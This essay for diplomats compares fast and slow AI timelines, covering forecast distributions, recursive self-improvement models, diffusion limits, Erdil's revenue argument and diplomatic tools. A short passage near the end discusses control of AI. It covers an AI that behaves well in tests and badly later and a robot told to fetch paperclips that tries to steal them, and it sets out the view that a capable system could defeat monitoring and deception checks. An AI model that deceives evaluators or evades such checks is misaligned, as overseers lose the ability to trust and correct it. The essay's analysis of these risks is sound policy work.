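# AI Timelines and Diplomacy: Planning for Superintelligence Within Years or a Transformation Over Decades

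## What are the two forecasts, and why do they matter to diplomats?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a particular level of ability or have a particular effect on the world. These forecasts matter for foreign policy because governments have begun to negotiate about AI, and an agreement does little good if it takes effect after the events it was meant to govern.

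A foreign ministry planning for 2027 has to decide how much staff time and political credit to spend on AI agreements, but its advisers' AI timelines differ by decades. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, writes that many leaders of frontier AI companies believe their systems could surpass human intelligence in every field within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical.

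### The fast forecast and the slow forecast

The fast forecast is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, is likely within years. Its proponents expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems take over AI research. *AI 2027*, the best-known statement of this forecast, is a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It predicted that the effects of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution.

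The slow forecast is that AI will transform economies and states over decades, because there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in the same month in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect a large change, but they doubt it will be sudden.

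The two camps expect much the same things over the next few years. In November 2025, members of both wrote a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI able to do virtually everything humans can do would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically the same. They also agreed that if such AI were developed and deployed within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. The essay grew out of a workshop where participants spent two days trying to find strongly held disagreements about the near term, and failed. A ministry that waits for events to show which camp is right may therefore wait a long time. The overlap may have shrunk since then, however. A year later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, titled a forecast update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion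 Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* defines it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, require a system to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The joint essay's "strong AGI" must learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate with copies of itself at least as well as top humans, and do so faster and more cheaply.

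A forecast can shift by many years depending on how demanding the milestone is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave that milestone a 95% chance of being reached by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system could pass such exams and still replace few professionals, so the date is a poor guide to AI's effects on the world.

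"AI as Normal Technology" rejects the word "superintelligence" and calls the idea incoherent as usually defined. It argues that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more, and that people who work with AI become more powerful as AI does. Negotiators who accept this argument may object to a treaty text that contains the word, whatever their country's interests.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, but found that most people who encountered this definition imagined something much smaller. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use the term for a smaller change, on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine. By that lower standard, Narayanan and Kapoor also predict transformative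 AI. Two advisers can therefore use the term in the same meeting and mean changes of very different sizes.

None of these thresholds is sharp. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can plan sensibly for the climb through it and later agree that they were inside, but they can't say which step took them in. The concept becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and Ord mentions an article in *Nature* that already argued for calling current systems AGI. If a treaty's duties began "when AGI arrives", the parties would probably start by arguing over whether it had.

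Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and people. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from invention, which creates new AI methods, and from innovation, which turns those methods into products. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

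An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and progress accelerates. Definitions differ in how much acceleration they require. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about a fairly exact version, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within less than five years. The possibility is now well within the mainstream of the field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its authors, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

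### A forecast is a spread of probabilities

An honest adviser can estimate the probability of AGI arriving over a range of years, but cannot name the year it will arrive. People usually reduce this range to the median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median leaves out much of what a ministry needs to know.

Suppose one adviser gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, 50% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2039. A second adviser gives it 25% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2035 and 75% by the end of 2060. Both report their median, 2035. If an agreement begun today would take effect at the end of 2029, the first adviser would expect it to be in time, very probably. The second would see a 25% chance that it would come too late, and a 25% chance that it would be in force for more than thirty years before AGI arrived.

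A median forecast can also move later as time passes without AGI. The second adviser gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If it hasn't arrived by then, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 falls from 50% to (50 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 33%, and the median moves to some year after 2035. A minister may well think the later date means the adviser made a mistake, but it follows from the original forecast.

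Real forecasts have this stretched shape. Ord reports one by Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, with a median four years away and a one-in-ten chance that AGI would take more than 25 years. Ord suggests that a policymaker who heard the full forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come, and that this would be closer to the truth than "four years". He adds that most people treat a named year as a deadline after which they can start complaining. *AI 2027* ran into this problem, and in November 2025 it added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

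Ord advises keeping a broad range of dates in mind, because well-informed people disagree and many of them are unsure themselves. He warns ministers against using that range to pick whichever credible date suits them. A mayor told that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot act as if it will stay quiet just because experts also find that credible.

His advice is harder to apply to the slow forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe a median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so a ministry that wants to weigh their view against a spread like Kokotajlo's has to estimate the probabilities itself.

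### Arrival date and speed of change

The survey by Grace and colleagues asked researchers separately about when AI would reach a given level and how quickly the world would change around that point. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of machines outperforming humans at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Those answers had barely changed since 2016, but according to Ord, expected arrival dates came about 30% closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds alone.

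Diplomats have reason to care about how fast AI changes the world, as well as when. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If technology speeds up tenfold and people do not, it is as though everyone were awake to make decisions for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The slow camp disputes the tenfold acceleration that this scenario assumes.

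Each question has two rough answers, which makes four cases:

- Early and sudden: governments face the change with whatever agreements and contacts they already have, and have little chance of finishing others once it begins.
- Early and gradual: negotiators need to start soon, but they can sign something modest and revise it as they watch the systems at work.
- Late and sudden: they have years to build institutions and methods of inspection, and must keep them alive through a long period in which nobody seems to need them.
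- Late and gradual: ordinary treaty-making can keep up, and the larger danger is to fix rules for a technology that then develops differently.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew the same grid in 2023, in a passage that the forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond* quotes. He thought the early and gradual case was the safest, partly because shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination". Readers of the post replied that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had intensified competition and made coordination worse, and some suspected he was justifying what the company wanted to do anyway. He preferred an early date largely as a means to a slower transition, which makes sense only if "early" and "sudden" mean different things.

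The usual framing of years against decades merges them, keeping the first and last cases and dropping the two in between. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, does something similar in the policy scenarios in *The future of AI*. In the "fast" branch, AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards general-purpose systems, while in the "gradual" branch, progress levels off and AI stays narrow. That leaves little room for a world in which very capable AI comes soon but spreads slowly.

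Yet such a world is compatible with the slow forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast, since benefits and risks arise mainly when people put the technology to use. Their claim is basically about how fast change happens. The fast forecast combines an early date with sudden change. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to them, first disputes the thesis that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists. A ministry whose advisers are decades apart should therefore ask each of them both when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly change will follow. The advisers may disagree less about the date than about what happens after it.

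### The tools of diplomacy

"An AI agreement" can mean anything from a regular meeting of scientists to a treaty with inspectors. These options differ in cost, how easily they can be reversed, and lead time, which is the time from the start of serious negotiation until the arrangement is in force and working. The entries below are rough and assume that governments are willing to talk.

| Tool | What it involves | Cost | Lead time | How easily a government can leave |
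|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between experts | Scientists and former officials compare views without binding anyone | Small, with some risk of giving away knowledge | Weeks to months | At once |
| Official dialogue | Diplomats meet on a schedule and report to their leaders | Senior officials' time | Months | At once, though a walkout sends a signal |
| Incident channel | Governments name contacts and agree to warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks | A staffed line, regular tests, some candour about failures | Months | Easily |
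| Voluntary commitments | States or companies publicly promise certain conduct, without legal penalty | Low to sign, higher to honour | Months to a year or two | Easily in law, with some loss of reputation |
| Binding agreement without inspection | States accept legal duties and trust each other's reports | Legal work and domestic approval | Usually years | By formal notice |
| Verified treaty | States accept limits and let others check that they keep them | Inspectors, technical methods, exposure of secrets | Usually years | By formal notice, with lasting effects |

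Leaders can set up an incident channel quickly after a scare. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. A verified treaty needs more than political will, because the parties must first have a means of verification, a way to check that each is keeping the agreement.

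Governments can mostly abandon the tools they can adopt quickly just as fast, which makes these tools easy to try but limits how much they reassure a rival. Leaving a treaty takes longer, and more of what it achieved remains. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 on six months' notice, but it and the Soviet Union had long since destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty. An AI treaty might also have a lasting effect, because a state that withdrew could not take back what inspectors had learned about its data centres.

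## Why do some forecasters expect superintelligence within years?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within years think that as AI systems handle longer and longer tasks, companies will use them to automate coding and then the rest of AI research. They expect the research to speed up and produce superintelligence before most of the economy has adopted the earlier systems. Their forecast does not depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI quickly, because they expect the decisive advances to happen inside a few companies.

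### From longer tasks to automated research

The first step relies on the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has found that time horizons have grown exponentially, and the AI 2027 website bases its forecast of automated coding on METR's work. Going from one-day tasks (8 working hours) to one-year tasks (about 2,000 working hours) takes eight doublings, or two years and eight months at one doubling every four months.

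Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to take over coding. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a revised forecast from December 2025, Kokotajlo wonders whether completing month-long tasks 80% of the time would be enough, or whether the tasks would have to be a hundred years long. The group also expects the trend to change pace, because limits on chips, investment and energy could slow it and AI's help with research could speed it up.

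The second step starts with coding because companies can collect plenty of data on it and check the results easily. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines a "superhuman coder" by the number and speed of its agents. Using 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.

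Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would make coding about 100 times faster but research only about five times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of a project's time, making it instantaneous would only double the project's speed. They estimate a larger gain partly because they expect a company with instant coding to set its priorities more flexibly, instead of dividing its chips among many projects at once as it does today. The *AI 2027* scenario itself uses a multiplier of four. It attributes about half of past progress to using more computing power, so making algorithmic progress four times faster only doubles the overall pace.

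Larger gains come when AI also takes over research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running and what to learn from them. The table gives the authors' median estimates, which assume that the computing power used for training stays fixed.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed of algorithmic research, compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
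|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job, faster and in many cheap copies | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's job, on the same terms | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 times | |

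The last column shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research to get much harder, with more than a century of human work between the first milestone and the last. They still expect AI to do that work in about a year, because at 250 times the human pace, 95 years of work takes less than five months. But their estimates are very uncertain. The 80% range for that last gap runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The table is therefore useful for understanding what they believe, but it is weak evidence that they are right.

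Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI research will be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees and says its model has no sudden jump either, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a different argument for rapid change in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Each year, the largest training runs use about 4.5 times more computing power, better algorithms make that computing power about three times as effective, and improvements made after the main training run may add another factor of three.

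Suppose AI does 1% as much research as humans, and its output grows 25-fold a year. After one year it does a quarter as much as humans, and after two years more than six times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument assumes that current trends continue after AI matches human researchers, but not that they accelerate. It therefore depends less than *AI 2027* on AI self-improvement, and more on having enough chips, power and money.

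### The feedback loop in numbers

A short calculation shows what has to be true for AI research to keep accelerating without more chips. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Let R be all the research that has gone into the software so far, and suppose that

S = R^r.

The exponent r measures how much research improves software. If r is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles the quality of the software, and if r is smaller, quality rises by less than that.

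If AI does all the research, the rate of new research is proportional to S, because better software lets the company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. Each time S doubles, the AI workforce becomes twice as productive, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

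With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last and progress speeds up. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research, so the doubled workforce needs 1.35 times as long and progress slows down, even though AI is still improving itself.

The next table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if the first took six months. That starting pace is a fourfold gain per year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the recent pace, which range from about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale to tenfold.

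| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | about 1.7 years |

In this model, a modest change in r separates a transformation over years from one over decades. The dividing line is r = 1, above which each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely good software after about four and a half years. No real process could do that, so r must eventually fall, and the practical question is how far AI advances before it does.

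A formal model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has the same threshold. Above it, each additional 1% of cumulative research raises the growth rate by (r − 1)%. For r = 1.2, the increase is only 0.2%, so an intelligence explosion that had just begun might look like ordinary progress to a government watching from outside.

Current estimates of r are mostly above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The timing depends heavily on the starting pace and the exact value of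 r. In the simple model above, a tenfold increase takes about 1.6 years with r = 1.9 but more than four years with r = 1.2. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

Those estimates apply when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while humans still do part of the work. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the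 near future.

They also explain how an acceleration could start and then stall. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. And if AI improves only one of two processes that training requires, the other will soon account for nearly all the cost. Outsiders could mistake such a spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Limits on computing power and experiments

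AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models.

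To include this limit in the feedback model, suppose for illustration that, with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the AI workforce increases the flow of new research by only 41%. With r = 1.2, each doubling of software quality would then take 26% longer than the last. Even with r = 1.9, each doubling would take about 2% longer, so progress would gradually slow and the explosion would end. Researchers don't know the true figure. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can replace extra computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

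*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, replies that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of the gains since 2020 came from better algorithms. This is a fair point, but companies found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing fast, so the record doesn't show how many they would have found with a fixed supply.

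A better reply is that small experiments may be enough. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion driven by software alone seems impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they add that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and that more research might improve those predictions. Lifland makes the related argument in the AI Futures Model that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips.

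Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. A company that needed a new run for every improvement could not produce a new generation of AI every few weeks. Companies could reduce this delay by improving models they have already trained, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

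Forecasters who expect rapid progress have partly accepted the objection. In its 2025 revision, the AI Futures Project added computing power for experiments to a model that had counted only labour, which delayed the expected arrival of superhuman coders by about a year. The group also found that its earlier timelines model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to software research. These and other corrections made its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. The group kept the structure of its argument but became less confident that progress would be so fast.

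### Research judgement

Coding gives quick feedback, because a program passes its tests or fails them. A decision about which research to pursue may take months to prove right or wrong, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. *AI 2027* includes this difficulty in its scenario, where the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its human engineers after automating coding, because research taste has proved hard to train.

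The company then uses its automated coders to build the training that the AI lacks. It gives about a thousand copies of the AI a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a set of research problems to work on together, and rewards them according to how impressive the results are. This might not work, because somebody has to judge which results are impressive, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that finding reliable answers to train on could be a huge obstacle. They put a 30% chance on the gap between coder and researcher being a scientific problem that needs new methods as well as more engineering. Even then, they guess that humans without AI help would solve it in 2 to 15 years.

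Their group's later model tests whether AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation if only AI's research taste improved, without better coding or more chips. In the median case, it would not. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model above. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as *AI 2027* assumed.

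A runaway loop driven by better research taste alone is no longer the central case in the best-known version of the fast forecast. The forecasters still expect a fairly quick transition, because companies would also be adding chips and improving their coding. After adjusting the results by judgement, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Either would be quick by the standards of treaty-making, but three years would leave governments some time to react.

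### From better software to power in the world

Even if the loop works and a company has software that outperforms its best researchers, the company still has to turn that software into economic or military power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computational biology to advance quickly, because researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, but particle physics and drug development would still depend on slow, expensive experiments.

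Narayanan and Kapoor think that such limits apply to most work that matters. They point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that the cars learned slowly because they needed far more examples than a person does, and it sees no reason to think AI will always need so many. This answers the claim that learning in the real world must take decades, but it is weaker evidence that a clinical trial or a new factory could go faster. The group concedes that industry, with its robots and buildings, presents more barriers than software does.

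These forecasters' main reply is that AI does not have to spread through the whole economy. They expect the boldest users to set the pace, and they focus on AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. The forecasters cite a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. They also note that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025.

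These figures show that officials will readily try AI, but not that it has given anyone much power, since an official who uses a chatbot every day may still make the same decisions. The group also argues that a company with superintelligence could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This argument assumes that AI will be extraordinarily good at persuasion, which the slow camp disputes.

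Cunningham and colleagues describe a middle possibility in which AI becomes far better at tasks with results that are easy to check, such as improving algorithms, while the broader abilities that most of the economy needs improve slowly for lack of data. AI research could then accelerate without faster economic growth. Governments would have more time to prepare for the economic effects, but perhaps not for the military ones. Cyber operations are largely digital, and Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in them into a decisive one. Its rivals might threaten to strike first.

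In the *AI 2027* scenario, the crisis between governments comes before superintelligence. OpenBrain keeps its second-generation research AI, Agent-2, from the public, and only about 200 employees and 50 US officials know what it can do. Chinese spies have infiltrated the company, and China steals the model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. At that point the AI has tripled the speed of research, and humans are still in charge of it.

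## Why do others expect a transformation that takes decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to set the pace of change, so their forecast could hold even if AI keeps improving. In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they wrote that neither disappointment with a new model nor a sudden breakthrough would be a reason to switch sides in the debate. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, also expects the change to take decades, but he bases his forecast on revenue and computing power.

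### From method to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan describes four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption by individuals, and the later adaptation of organisations and laws. The last two make up diffusion.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
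| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials comparing people with and without the product | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

Each stage depends on the one before it, but developers also need feedback from later stages to improve earlier ones, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. Slow adoption can therefore delay improvements to the technology itself.

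Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly identifying cases that doctors already suspected.

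Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce this caution, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the caution will continue. But their examples are narrow tools. A hospital loses little by rejecting a slightly more accurate risk score, and it might adopt a system sooner if that system could do much of a doctor's work.

Organisations also depend on tacit knowledge, which staff have but nobody has written down. An AI system can't learn it by reading, so it may have to learn on the job, separately in each industry or even each organisation. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy make it harder to share what these systems learn. Some knowledge doesn't exist yet and requires experiments on people, such as trials of new drugs or economic policies, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them.

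Benchmarks, like exam questions, are a poor guide to these obstacles and to AI's effects because they test work that can be marked against a correct answer. A lawyer's most valuable work, for instance, involves judgement and has no single correct answer. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan counters with projections that the profession will grow for decades. He says this doesn't seem to be due to anything radiologists are known to do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

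Institutions can be even slower to change. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If AI helps lawyers on both sides of a case work faster, they may simply file more documents.

### Electrification

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric dynamos remained "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years. David wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity either.

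At first, a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, because the rest of the factory stayed the same. Around 1900, factories typically used "group drive", in which one motor turned many machines through overhead shafts and belts. Owners needed heavy buildings to support the shafts, and built them with several storeys to keep the shafts short. In the 1920s, they moved to "unit drive", with a separate motor for each machine. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order the work required, and repair one section without stopping the others. They also had to train workers differently and give them more autonomy.

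Engineers had seen the potential of electric factories by 1900, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper. But owners had little reason to scrap steam and water power that still worked, so the best electric factories appeared first in expanding industries, such as tobacco and transport equipment.

Even a change this large may not visibly change the rate of economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on US income per person, which has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that includes electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers.

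Electrification is an imperfect comparison for AI. An office worker can open a new AI system on the computer she already has, so old machinery causes much less delay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now release a new ability to everyone at once, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because changing how people work was always the slow part. David's history supports them on this point. A more serious difference is that an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory, but AI might. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading, whereas a microscope helps people make further discoveries. The history of electrification cannot show whether AI will do the same, and they call AI's effect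 on innovation a crucial open question.

### Revenue and computing power

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all the work that people can do remotely, and a chance of around 30% that this will happen within ten years.

He calculates that people earn about $20 trillion a year from such work, and assumes that AI revenue would have to reach a similar level to replace it. If revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing at the rate he observed, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but has doubled at most twice since then, after adjusting for inflation.

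In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He says the exact figure isn't essential, because any slowdown would give a forecast of several decades, but a rough calculation suggests that his forecast depends on how sharp the slowdown is. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, the whole process takes about 26 years when the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, but only about ten years when it falls by 10%. Nvidia's quarterly accounts will provide evidence on how quickly growth is slowing.

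Erdil supports his date by comparing chips with brains. By his figures, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had about as much computing power as four million human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the same rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the world's chips would in 20 years have about ten times as much computing power as all human brains combined.

Erdil thinks AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces, because its advantage shrinks on the tasks that brains evolved to do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. He admits that AI software might be more or less efficient than a brain, so this is a default guess.

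Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks explosive growth is quite plausible once AI has automated much of the economy, because the economy could then supply far more chips and data. His forecast is therefore closer to the late and sudden case than to the late and gradual one.

### Intelligence, power and control

Slow adoption doesn't by itself make advanced AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for its safety separately, building on their claim that power matters more than intelligence. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI alone with people who use AI, and doubt that it would be much more capable.

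In chess, a human partner can do little better than accept the computer's move, but "AI as Normal Technology" argues that few real tasks are like this. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much depends on chance that good teams are already near the limit. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The paper gives little weight to experiments in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often do that willingly. This prediction is narrow, so evidence that AI is extremely persuasive would not necessarily disprove it.

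If they are right, people can keep control by limiting what AI systems have the power to do. Asking a human to approve every decision would lose most of the benefit, and the human would probably start approving everything. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest methods that other industries already use. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Monitoring software can alert a person when something unusual happens. Engineers can give each system access only to what it needs, and build in circuit breakers like those that stock exchanges strengthened after the "flash crash" of 2010.

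People who expect a slower transformation also expect organisations to test AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before letting it run a factory. An AI might behave well in tests and badly later, but they regard this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine the system's internal workings and use other AI to detect deception. People who expect superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system would defeat these checks. The disagreement again depends on whether AI can greatly outperform people assisted by AI.

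Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other to the bottom on safety, because most accidents harm the country that allowed them. They note that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. However, they exclude military AI from their analysis and cyberattacks on other countries from this argument, and foreign ministries have most reason to fear a race in those two areas.

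### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put resilience first, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it arises. They reject nonproliferation, which restricts powerful AI to a few actors, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Phishing shows why they prefer defences outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a thief, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against scams written by either people or AI. They would likewise guard against biological weapons mainly by screening orders for dangerous materials.

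In a May 2026 essay for their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for resilience therefore depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. They think this is true in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them first. If attackers came to gain more, slow diffusion in the rest of the economy would be little help.

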